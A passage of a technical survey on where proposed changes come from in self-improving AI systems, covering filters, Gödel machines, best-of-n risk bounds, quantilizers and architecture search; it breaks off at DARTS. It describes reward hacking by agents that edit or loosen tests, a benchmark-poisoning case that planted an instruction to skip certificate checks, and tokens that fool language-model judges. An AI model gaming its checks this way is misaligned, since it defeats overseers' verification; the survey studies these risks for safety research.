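# Where Proposed Changes Come From in AI Systems That Improve Themselves

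## What a proposal is and where it sits in a self-improvement loop

A self-improving AI system makes lasting changes to itself and does its later work with the changed version. A change can be as small as an extra line in the instructions that a language model reads before each task, or as large as a new model trained on data that the old one produced. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the attempts to build them, starting with the symbolic programs of the 1980s and ending with today's agents, which are language models equipped to act as well as to answer.

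Every AI system that improves itself needs a source of candidate changes, called proposals, and a check for selecting which ones to keep. An engineer can build one well and the other badly.

### The loop

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide the loop into four steps: diagnose a weakness, propose changes, evaluate them, and install those that pass. One of their examples is a coding agent, a language model that edits software and submits its edits as patches. This agent keeps submitting patches without testing them. It may also edit its own instructions.

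In the diagnosis step, the agent reviews records of its past work and finds its habit of submitting code without running the tests. It then proposes a new instruction to run the tests before submitting. It evaluates the proposal by using the new instruction on a held-out set of coding tasks. If the results meet the acceptance criteria, the instruction goes into the agent's standing prompt and applies to every later task. A reminder used for only one submission would not count as self-improvement in this sense, because it would not carry over to later tasks.

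The system does not change until the last step, so a proposal alone does no lasting harm. But the diagnosis already narrows what the agent will propose. An agent that blamed its failures on slow tests would suggest different instructions from one that blamed them on missing tests. Many systems do not have separate steps for diagnosis and proposal. A language model can do both in a single reply, and a random mutation operator (a procedure that takes an existing design and returns an altered one) does no diagnosis.

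### The basic terms

The proposer is the part of a system that produces candidate changes. It can be a random operator, a trained controller, a language model or a whole agent. Suppose we run the coding agent's proposal step a hundred times on the same records. Seventy replies might add "run all the tests before submitting", twenty-nine might add "run the tests for the files you changed", and one might add "if a test fails, change the test". These shares estimate the proposal distribution, which is the probability of each possible change given what the proposer has been shown. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, write it as Q(· | F), where F is the completed history of earlier rounds. The definition includes the history because the same model will make different proposals when given different records.

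The support of the distribution is the set of changes that have more than zero probability. It lies inside the search space, which is the set of designs that can be expressed in the form the system may edit. If the coding agent may edit only its instruction file, a change to the model's weights is outside the search space and therefore outside the support. A permitted change is also outside the support if the proposer has no way of producing it. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every string of text at least a tiny probability, so in practice it matters more whether a change is likely enough to appear within the number of attempts the budget allows.

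A filter is any test, score, proof, judge or human review that decides whether to keep a proposed change. Many papers call it a gate. A filter's false acceptance rate is the probability that it keeps an unsafe proposal. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses this rate to express the risk at each step.

The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that make it an agent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts the loop that calls the model, the rules for trimming long conversations, and the permissions that limit what the agent can do as parts of the harness. Ren and colleagues prefer the word "scaffold", while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for things like the system prompt and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the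 loop that runs the model. The broader sense of "harness" is more useful for discussing what an agent may edit, since a self-editing agent can often change both the scaffolding and the loop.

An archive stores earlier candidates, from which a system picks parents and examples for new proposals. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), in which coding agents modify themselves, keeps one. Wei and colleagues distinguish adding a candidate to an archive, which keeps it available for further search, from adopting it, which means using it on later tasks. A variant that was never adopted can therefore still be the parent of an adopted one.

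### What a change can touch

A proposal can alter a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). It can alter the weights (the numbers set during training), either directly or through the choice of training data. It can also alter the harness or the improvement procedure, including the proposer. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the model as slower and more stable, and changes around it as faster and easier to reverse.

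Pu and colleagues give three versions of the coding agent that start from the same diagnosis and change different things. The first adds the instruction to run tests, as above. The second instead revises the rule that selects training examples, so that later training includes more corrected cases of missed tests. The third changes the procedure that revises such selection rules, so that it searches over several candidate rules instead of adjusting a rule directly from failure counts.

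Each of these changes takes longer to judge than the last. A batch of coding tasks can test the new instruction. Testing the selection rule requires a trial training run, and testing the new procedure requires whole trial cycles of improvement, because the procedure produces further proposals. A flaw in the procedure may show up only in changes that the system makes much later.

### Producing variants and selecting among them

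*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the biological terms variation, selection and inheritance to describe one round of improvement as three operations. The updater draws a set of candidates D from Q(· | S, X), where S is the system's present state and X is the experience available to it. A selection rule picks one candidate from D, and a third operation applies it to S to produce the next state.

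In EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, the program supplied variation and a person did much of the selection. The program stored its own problem-solving rules as code that it could alter and test. Ren and colleagues, following an older criticism, note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

Selection can only work on what variation supplies. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, put a number on this. They call a change qualified if it helps enough on tasks the agent fails and disturbs little on tasks it already does well. Let P be the probability that one run of the proposer produces a qualified change. After N independent runs, the probability that the system adopts a qualified change is at most

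1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

which is simply the probability that at least one such change is in the pool. If P is 1 in 100, fifty runs give a ceiling of about 39%. If P is 1 in 1,000, the ceiling is about 5%, and a better filter cannot raise it. When P is zero the system can run forever and adopt nothing qualified. Cai and colleagues use the same quantity to sort out why an agent has stopped improving: the proposer may rarely produce a good change, or it may produce good changes that the validation data are too thin to confirm. They also construct a case in which a successful first update leaves P at zero from then on. This is possible because the updated agent writes the next proposals.

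What a filter accepts also depends on what the proposer offers. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a filter that rejects everything makes no false acceptances. The paper's own statistical filter limits the chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the system, but the paper says explicitly that this does not guarantee finding improvements. Nor can a filter accept a harmful change that no proposer offers.

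### The Gödel machine

In the clearest case, the filter is a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which formally defines success.

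The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite, and a proof under construction. The machine runs switchprog only when the proof establishes that switching now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search. Because continuing to search covers every rewrite the searcher might find later, the machine does not accept a small gain at the expense of a bigger one. The instructions for building proofs also prevent false steps.

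If the axioms are consistent and true of the world, this filter never accepts a rewrite that lowers expected utility. It does miss some good rewrites, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that a sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unprovable, and the machine must pass over any improvement it cannot prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a related result, that no automatic filter that always finishes can accept all improvements and nothing else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the filter on its own code, then behaves badly if the filter accepts it and well if the filter rejects it. Schmidhuber's design misses some improvements but keeps the guarantee against bad rewrites, which is the one that matters for safety, at least as far as the utility function describes safety.

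The searcher still needs candidates, so it tests "proof techniques", which are short programs that output proofs. It starts with a probability distribution P over these programs, which Schmidhuber calls the initial bias. No proof settles the choice of P. In his example, a technique w built from K possible instructions has probability K to the power of minus its length, so shorter programs are more probable. In phase i of the search, the searcher tries every technique with probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ and gives each one at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A technique that needs f steps therefore finishes once 2ⁱ reaches f / P(w), and the total search time up to that point is proportional to f / P(w).

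If K = 10, a technique eight instructions long has a probability of one in a hundred million. One with twelve instructions has a probability of one in a trillion, so it takes ten thousand times as much search to find, even if it runs equally fast. Schmidhuber can call the search optimal because the constant 1 / P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. But that constant can be so large that a machine with a finite lifetime never produces a given rewrite.

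Two Gödel machines with the same axioms, utility function and proof requirement could thus make different first rewrites if their initial distributions over proof techniques differed. Each rewrite would be provably useful under the shared utility function. If that function left out some harm, one rewrite might cause it and the other not, yet either would pass the filter. Schmidhuber says that his optimality theorem holds "with respect to whichever initial proof searcher we choose". He also expects that some useful rewrites would change the distribution over proof techniques, so the machine would be revising its own proposer.

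### The question to ask

To test how the proposer affects safety, researchers can keep the filter fixed, change the proposer, and compare the safety of the changes that the system accepts. For a fair comparison, both proposers should start with the same system and records and make the same number of proposals. Pu and colleagues warn that extra attempts can make a proposer look better even if it hasn't changed, because the best of a hundred tries usually beats the best of ten. The comparison also has to allow for drift, because once two runs accept different changes, their histories differ, and so do all their later proposals.

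Gao and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the proposer fixed and changing the filter, on three benchmarks with two language models. With a filter that accepted any candidate scoring above the current version, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% with their statistical filter. This large effect explains why researchers concerned with reliability have worked on filters. Comparisons that isolate the proposer are rarer and mostly measure performance. For instance, *Hyperagents* (2026) tests a version of its system in which the part that writes modifications stays fixed for the entire run, to measure how much of the gain in task scores comes from letting that part improve.

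A filter's false acceptance rate can change even when the filter stays the same, because the rate is an average over the unsafe proposals that arrive, and some are easier to catch than others. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer able to anticipate the filter can try to pass it instead of trying to improve the system. The proposer can therefore affect both how many unsafe changes reach the filter and how many of those get through.

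### What shapes a proposer

The changes a proposer offers depend largely on what it may edit, its built-in preferences, the information it reads, and the pressure it was trained under.

The space comes first because it limits which changes the system can make. *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a model make bounded edits to declared parts of its harness while the model and the evaluator stay fixed. If the coding agent can edit only its instruction file, it cannot rewrite a test. If it can also write to the test folder, it can change a test itself as well as suggest the change. When the score counts passing tests, that edit may score best, which would be reward hacking, meaning that it raises the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

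Within that space, preferences make some changes far more likely to be proposed than others. The Gödel machine's designer specified its preference for short programs, but nobody specified a language model's preferences, so people usually have to find them by sampling from the model.

Information can change what a proposer suggests even when its preferences and the space of changes it can propose stay the same. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who poisoned the benchmark that a Hyperagents system learned from. The tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software refuses to trust. The part of the system that writes modifications added a lasting instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

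Training pressure often creates the preferences, but it needs separate attention because it can continue while the loop runs. Pu and colleagues cite a study of research ideas by Si and colleagues, in which simpler ideas raised the average reward but did not improve the best achievable result. A coding agent trained on whether its proposed instructions are accepted would be under similar pressure, and would learn to write instructions that pass the held-out tasks by any means that works.

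## How the mix of proposals sets the risk that passes a fixed check

Three numbers determine how much harm gets past a filter. Let u be the share of proposals that are unsafe, b the filter's false acceptance rate, and a the probability that the filter accepts a safe proposal. A proposal then has probability ub of being unsafe and passing, and probability (1 − u)a of being safe and passing. The unsafe share of accepted changes is therefore

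ub / (ub + (1 − u)a)

Take a filter with b = 1% and a = 20%. The second figure is low because the filter also rejects changes that are safe but useless. Three proposers that each send it 1,000 proposals would get these results:

| Unsafe share of proposals | Safe changes accepted (average) | Unsafe changes accepted (average) | Unsafe share of accepted changes | Chance of accepting at least one unsafe change |
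|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 10% | 180 | 1 | 0.55% | 63% |
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | 99% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − ub)¹⁰⁰⁰, which assumes that the proposals are independent.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted change is unsafe equal the odds that a proposed change is unsafe, u / (1 − u), multiplied by b / a. This filter therefore divides the odds by 20. Raising the unsafe share of proposals from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds for proposals by 99. To keep the unsafe share of accepted changes at 0.05% after that increase, an engineer would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 1% to about 0.01% without rejecting more safe changes.

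If each unsafe change wastes a little money until someone removes it, the average number of unsafe changes accepted is a good measure of the risk. If a single unsafe change could disable the filter, the chance of accepting at least one matters more. When 1% of proposals are unsafe, that chance is one in ten, even though 99.95% of the accepted changes are safe.

Repeating a proposal changes the chance that the filter accepts any unsafe change. Suppose a proposer offers the same unsafe change 500 times, and the filter always gives the same verdict on the same change. The filter then accepts all 500 copies or none. If there is a 1% chance that it is wrong about this change, the chance of at least one unsafe acceptance is also 1%. With 500 different unsafe changes, each with an independent 1% chance of acceptance, it would be about 99%. The average number accepted is five in both cases.

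Published error rates for filters built from language models vary widely, and most concern mathematics, where the filter has to catch wrong answers instead of unsafe changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which collects many of these measurements, cites a language model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of competition problems. Filtering with that judge divides the odds that an answer is wrong by only 2.5. AceMath-7B-RM, a model specialised in scoring mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which divides the odds by about 30. If 10% of the incoming answers were wrong, 4.3% of the accepted answers would be wrong with the language model judge and 0.4% with AceMath.

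### Why the false acceptance rate depends on the proposer

AceMath's 2.0% comes from a test on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting text. A proposer's own mistakes may be harder to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong output its own probability of passing the filter, and b is the average of these probabilities over the unsafe proposals that arrive.

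Suppose the coding agent makes two kinds of unsafe proposal. Some delete a failing test, and the filter passes 0.1% of these. Others loosen a test so that it accepts slightly wrong results, and the filter passes 30% of these. If 97% of the unsafe proposals delete tests, b is about 1%. If the two kinds are equally common, b is about 15%, even though the filter is the same.

An agent that proposes unsafe changes less often can still have a higher share of unsafe changes among those accepted. Suppose a = 20%. If 10% of an agent's proposals are unsafe and most of those delete tests, 0.55% of its accepted changes are unsafe. If only 1% of another agent's proposals are unsafe, but those loosen tests as often as they delete them, the share is 0.75%.

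Repeating the check may not help either. If a filter passes a random 1% of unsafe proposals, a second independent run cuts this to 0.01%. But if the 1% are changes the filter always misses, the second run catches none of them. Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judge models together amounted to about two independent votes.

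*Variation in Verification* (2025) measured how the source of errors affects a fixed judge. Several verifier models each graded answers from weaker and stronger generators. The verifiers recognised correct answers well whichever model wrote them, but they rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from strong generators. Weak generators made errors that were easy to spot, such as self-contradictions. Strong generators might miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the solution looked sound.

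*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found what looks like the opposite. It filtered solutions with unit tests, which run a piece of code and check the results. Weaker models were more likely to produce solutions that passed the standard tests but failed a more thorough set. The two findings are compatible because the number of wrong solutions that pass depends on both how often a model is wrong and how often its errors pass. For example, if a weak model is wrong 60% of the time and 5% of its errors pass, 3% of its output is wrong and passes. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 20% of its errors pass, the figure is 2%. Unit tests also don't evaluate the explanation that comes with the code, so a persuasive argument doesn't help a wrong solution pass.

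Greater ability makes honest mistakes rarer, but not necessarily reward hacking. A capable proposer that learned to optimize for passing the filter could have both a high u and a high b. *Checking the Checkers* gives an idea of how high b can go. Single symbols or stock phrases for opening an argument raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both now old models. Tokens found by searching a judge's own output distribution raised the rate above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset pairs. That last result is an upper bound, and more realistic versions of the attack reached at most 58%.

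### What drawing more candidates does

Many systems draw several candidates for each change they keep, most simply by drawing until one passes the filter. The probability that the passing candidate is unsafe is again ub / (ub + (1 − u)a), however many draws it takes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that, for the same reason, some weak models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, however many attempts they made.

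Other systems draw n candidates, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the winner, assuming that no two different candidates have the same score. Let p be the probability that a single draw produces a particular candidate. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than this candidate, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, so that F − G = p. The candidate wins when all n draws score no higher than it does but not all of them score lower. The probability of this is

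Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹)

Each of the n terms in the long bracket is at most 1, so the whole expression is at most np. Taking the best of n therefore multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n.

The limit also holds for unsafe changes as a group, because the winner can be unsafe only if at least one of the draws is. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the probability that the best of 100 is unsafe is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The probability reaches this limit if every unsafe change outscores every safe one, which could happen if editing the tests were the surest way to pass them. If unsafe changes score badly, selection lowers this probability. In an example from Beirami and colleagues with two equally likely outcomes, best-of-n selection picks the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for n = 10.

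Drawing more candidates brings smaller and smaller gains, while the upper bound on risk keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n candidates beats a single fresh draw at most n / (n + 1) of the time. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises this limit only from 91% to 99%, but selection can then make a rare unsafe change up to 100 times as likely, rather than up to 10 times.

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far selection has moved a model's output. It is the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, averaged over the selected outputs. Many papers give its value for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues show that this is only an upper bound. In their example with two outcomes, the true value never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

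The divergence is an average, so it can also stay within a limit while a rare disaster becomes much more likely. If selection makes a one-in-a-million harmful change 100 times as likely, that change adds less than 0.0005 to the divergence, whose upper bound for n = 100 is about 3.6.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way of choosing that fixes the multiplier in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this method, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction t, keeping the base distribution's relative weights.

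The bound has a short proof. Let p(x) be the probability of action x under the base distribution, and q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has total probability t, so an action inside it has q(x) = p(x) / t. An action outside it has q(x) = 0, and an action on the boundary falls somewhere between. Hence q(x) ≤ p(x) / t for every action, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

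expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/t) × expected cost of the base distribution

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Suppose an unsafe action has a cost of 1 and a safe one has a cost of 0. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is unsafe, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% picks an unsafe action with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are unsafe, because the bound holds for every cost function.

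Best-of-n has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with t = 1/n. Taylor proved that no strategy under that ceiling has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 10 averages 0.91, while the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top tenth, averages 0.95.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, but optimising as hard as possible might leave only the rotten one to choose. It also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. In a self-improvement loop, the proposer supplies that distribution. If 5% of proposals are unsafe and the system picks from the top 1%, the upper bound on the share of unsafe choices is 5% divided by 1%, or 500%, so every choice could still be unsafe.

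MIRI acknowledges that repeated choices are another weakness. Suppose a system picks from the top tenth of its proposals in each of three rounds, and the base distribution stays the same. If the harms of the three changes add up, the expected total is at most ten times what the base distribution would cause. But the harm may come from a combination of three changes that are harmless separately, and that combination can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely.

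Carey examines when the guarantee is worth having by splitting true performance into the score and a hidden part the score leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden part can be very bad but has a limit on how good it can be. If the limit is instead on how bad it can be, either maximising the score or imitating the base distribution gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

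Carey also tested the method in three simulated environments, using human demonstrations as the base. In one, a car should climb to a finish line, but the score rewards only movement to the right. Agents trained to maximise the score got high scores in all three environments but did badly at the real task, where the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, picking from the top 1% helped substantially in a task with a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and in a pinball game, which was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

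According to *when to use quantilization*, quantilization suits tasks where doing modestly better than a human demonstrator is enough, and where the person has put everything important into the score or the demonstrations. This makes it a poor fit for a loop meant to go far beyond its starting point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect this kind of limited optimisation to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and significantly lowers performance.

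### Finite risk and unlimited improvement

If unsafe proposals keep arriving at a steady rate and b stays above zero, the system will almost certainly accept one eventually. A designer who wants the loop to run forever might therefore make the filter stricter over time. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens examines whether such a filter can meet two conditions. The false acceptance rates over all rounds must add up to a finite total, which keeps risk bounded. The acceptance rates for safe proposals must add up to infinity, so that improvement never stops.

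A filter that accepts fewer unsafe proposals also accepts fewer safe ones. In Scrivens's main example, the filter measures one feature of each proposal. The feature follows a bell curve for each group, and the curve for safe proposals is centered one standard deviation above the curve for unsafe ones. The best filter that passes 1% of unsafe proposals accepts 9.2% of safe ones. The best filter that passes one unsafe proposal in a million accepts only about 87 safe ones in a million, so it rejects almost everything.

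Scrivens's impossibility theorem covers cases where the false acceptance rate, b, falls at least as fast as c / nᵖ in round n, with p greater than 1. In each round, the rate of accepting safe proposals, a, is at most C × bᵝ, where β is less than 1 and C depends on how far the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals overlap. If they overlap enough, β can be close enough to 1 that these upper bounds have a finite sum over all rounds. The expected number of accepted improvements is then also finite, so the system eventually stops improving. Scrivens concedes that the theorem does not cover slower schedules, such as 1 / (n ln² n).

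A related result applies to runs of limited length. Suppose the false acceptance rates in the bell curve example may add up to at most 1. The filter can then accept at most about 33 safe changes over 10,000 proposals and about 87 over a million, so making the run a hundred times as long less than triples the limit. A filter that could prove half of the million proposals safe would accept 500,000.

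Scrivens builds such a filter for changes to a model's weights. It accepts a change only if the new weights are close enough to a known safe version for a mathematical bound to rule out harm, so it works only if the proposer makes small changes. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 sampled changes inside the filter's boundary were safe, and the filter accepted 35% of safe changes. But "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. The boundary also depended on a constant that Scrivens estimated but did not prove.

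Scrivens measures the risk of each round by b alone, so the unsafe share of proposals, u, does not appear in either theorem. If b adds up to 1 over all rounds, that means one expected unsafe acceptance only if every proposal is unsafe. For a given tolerance of risk, the number of safe changes the filter can accept depends heavily on u. Suppose the bell curves are the same as before and a designer tolerates one expected unsafe acceptance in a million proposals. If half the proposals are unsafe, b can be at most two in a million, and the filter accepts about 76 safe changes. If 1% are unsafe, b can be as high as one in 10,000, and the filter accepts about 3,200.

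An improving proposer could even get around the theorem. If u fell as 1 / n² while b stayed at 1% and a at 20%, the system would break Scrivens's condition on b, but the expected number of unsafe acceptances over an endless run would be below 0.02, and the system would go on accepting improvements. It would be hard to make u fall like that in a system that keeps rewriting itself.

### A finite number of proposals

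Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic filter can be perfect, and they extend the proof to searchers. A searcher has an easier job because it only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and it may read the proposer's code. Even so, no searcher can always succeed, because the proposer can list a program that simulates the search and works badly only if the search picks it. Randomising the filter does not remove the problem. Hiding the filter makes such a proposal harder to write, but it still exists.

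The guarantee holds again if the searcher considers only the first B proposals, runs each for at most T steps, and limits the time spent generating each one. It can then try them all. It never returns a change that fails to raise the score within T steps, and it returns one that succeeds if any of the B proposals does. A proposal can no longer defeat the search by simulating it, because the search takes more than T steps.

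This guarantee covers only the score measured within T steps. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises every time while true performance falls. In an example with ten tasks, the starting program can solve all ten, but too slowly to finish within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. None of the proposals is designed to deceive the filter. Occasional retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

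The filter would also have accepted better proposals. A proposer that sped up one task per round and left the others alone would reach the same score of 5 after five rounds, and its program would still solve all ten tasks.

### Which assumptions real systems meet

Real systems have time limits and finite budgets, and Moser and colleagues place automated research loops in this bounded setting. Their impossibility proof therefore does not rule out a reliable filter for such a loop's measured score, but that score can still drift away from true performance. A proposer also cannot make the self-referring proposal if it gets no feedback from the filter and cannot model it. Few self-improving systems meet this condition, since a proposer usually learns from the record of which changes passed.

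Scrivens assumes that proposals vary continuously, which suits small adjustments to a model's weights. Prompts and code are discrete, and a filter may be able to identify some edits to them as safe with certainty, such as spelling corrections in comments. But the same limit applies to discrete edits if the filter can distinguish only finitely many kinds of edit and every kind includes both safe and unsafe examples. Then a can never exceed a fixed multiple of b, so a finite total for b forces a finite total for a.

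The assumption that safe and unsafe proposals overlap is realistic for many systems. Scrivens cites measurements on three physical control systems in which the two groups were only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations apart. Under the bell curve model, with a separation of 0.09, the best filter that passes 1% of unsafe proposals passes only about 1.3% of safe ones. The assumption of an endless run, however, is an idealisation. Scrivens accepts that an ordinary classifier may be good enough for runs of up to about 100 proposals with a generous risk budget.

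Self-modifying systems are least likely to meet the assumption that the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay the same. Scrivens offers an extension to changing distributions, but it requires a limit on how they change and, in some cases, a false acceptance rate that falls faster. The calculation for 1,000 proposals also holds u, a and b fixed, but one accepted change to the proposer can change all three. An engineer would then have to measure b again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* adds that the measurement must use the proposer's own errors, because artificial ones can make a filter look better than it is.

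## Architecture search: proposals drawn from a space that people define

Neural architecture search automates part of the design of neural networks. A program proposes an arrangement of layers and connections, trains a network built that way, and uses the network's score to decide what to try next. Most of these programs improve other networks, not themselves, but their proposals are still the easiest to study because people define in advance the set of designs a program can propose. A researcher can count those designs and compare any method of proposing them with random selection.

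The methods that established the field date from 2016 to 2018 and are no longer current. But their proposers are simple enough to describe completely, which is rarely true of the language models that newer systems use.

### Drawing at random

A search space usually covers a cell, a small block that the full network uses repeatedly. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, explain how to draw one for a network that predicts text. The cell has eight nodes in a fixed order. Each node takes its input from the cell's own input or from any earlier node, and applies one of four simple functions to it. Node 1 therefore has one possible source, node 2 has two, and node 8 has eight. The number of possible cells is

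8! × 4⁸ ≈ 2.6 billion

A random proposer chooses among options with equal probability and takes no input, so earlier results don't affect later proposals. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which returns a single draw, from random search, which scores many draws and returns the best. Both use the same proposer, and random search adds only the scoring and selection.

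### Training a controller

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the equal probabilities with a trained controller, a small recurrent network that makes one choice at a time and uses each choice as input when making the next. To design an image classifier, the controller chooses each layer's filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chooses which earlier layers each layer connects to.

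The system builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through the data, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. The reward R is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. After a batch of m designs, the system moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice in design k, Rₖ is that design's reward, and b is a moving average of earlier rewards. Following the gradient of log P makes a choice more likely. If a design's reward is above b, Rₖ − b is positive and every choice in the design becomes more likely, including choices that contributed nothing. If the reward is below b, all the design's choices become less likely.

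The controller's weights start as small random numbers, so its first proposals are close to random. Training then shifts the probabilities without reducing any of them to exactly zero, so the controller can still propose any architecture in the space.

The controller trained 12,800 designs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 800 networks training at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, credits this work with starting the modern revival of the field. The controller's own design had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which produced the best network, with an error rate of 3.65% against 3.74% for a comparable human design.

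### Mutating a parent

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used a proposer that doesn't learn. The program keeps a population of 100 trained networks, starting with randomly drawn architectures. In each cycle, it picks 25 networks at random and creates a child from the most accurate one by making one random mutation. It adds the child to the population regardless of its accuracy and removes the oldest network. Removing the oldest instead of the worst keeps the search from settling too early on a few good designs.

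The cells in this space start with two inputs, called states 0 and 1. Each step applies one operation to an existing state and another operation to an existing state, then adds the results to make a new state. The list of operations has eight entries: five kinds of convolution, which pass learned filters over the image, two kinds of pooling, which summarise neighbouring values, and the identity, which changes nothing. A small cell with two steps could look like this:

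state 2 = average-pool(0) + max-pool(1)

state 3 = convolution-3×3(2) + identity(0)

One type of mutation replaces an operation. It might turn max-pool into a 5×5 convolution, so that the first line becomes average-pool(0) + convolution-5×5(1). The other type changes which state an operation reads, so identity(0) might become identity(1).

The cell has four operations, and a mutation could replace each with any of seven others, which gives 28 neighbours. Each operation in the first step could read one other state instead, and each in the second step could read either of two others, which adds six more neighbours, for a total of 34 out of 147,456 possible cells of this size. A real design has two different cells with five steps each. If each step can read only the states made before it, a real design has 200 neighbours in a space of about 3 × 10²⁹.

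The neighbours are not equally likely. The program leaves the parent unchanged 5% of the time and divides the rest equally between the two types of mutation. In the small cell, it switches max-pool from state 1 to state 0 with probability 0.475 × 1/4, or about 12%, and turns max-pool into a 5×5 convolution with probability 0.475 × 1/4 × 1/8, or about 1.5%. These probabilities differ only because the two lists have different lengths.

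A single proposal can reach only 34 new cells, but a chain of at most eight mutations can turn any two-step cell into any other. The search completes such a chain only if each intermediate cell is selected as a parent before it leaves the population.

### Following a gradient

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with separate candidates during the search. Where a cell would normally have one operation between two nodes, they put all the possible operations there at once and mix their outputs:

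output(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] × o(x)

Each α is a number that the search can adjust. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, they contribute 67%, 24% and 9% of the output.

The search then has two nested goals. The network's weights w should minimise the loss (the measure of error) on the training data, and the α values should minimise the loss on separate validation data, given the best weights:

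minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) minimises L_train(w, α) over w

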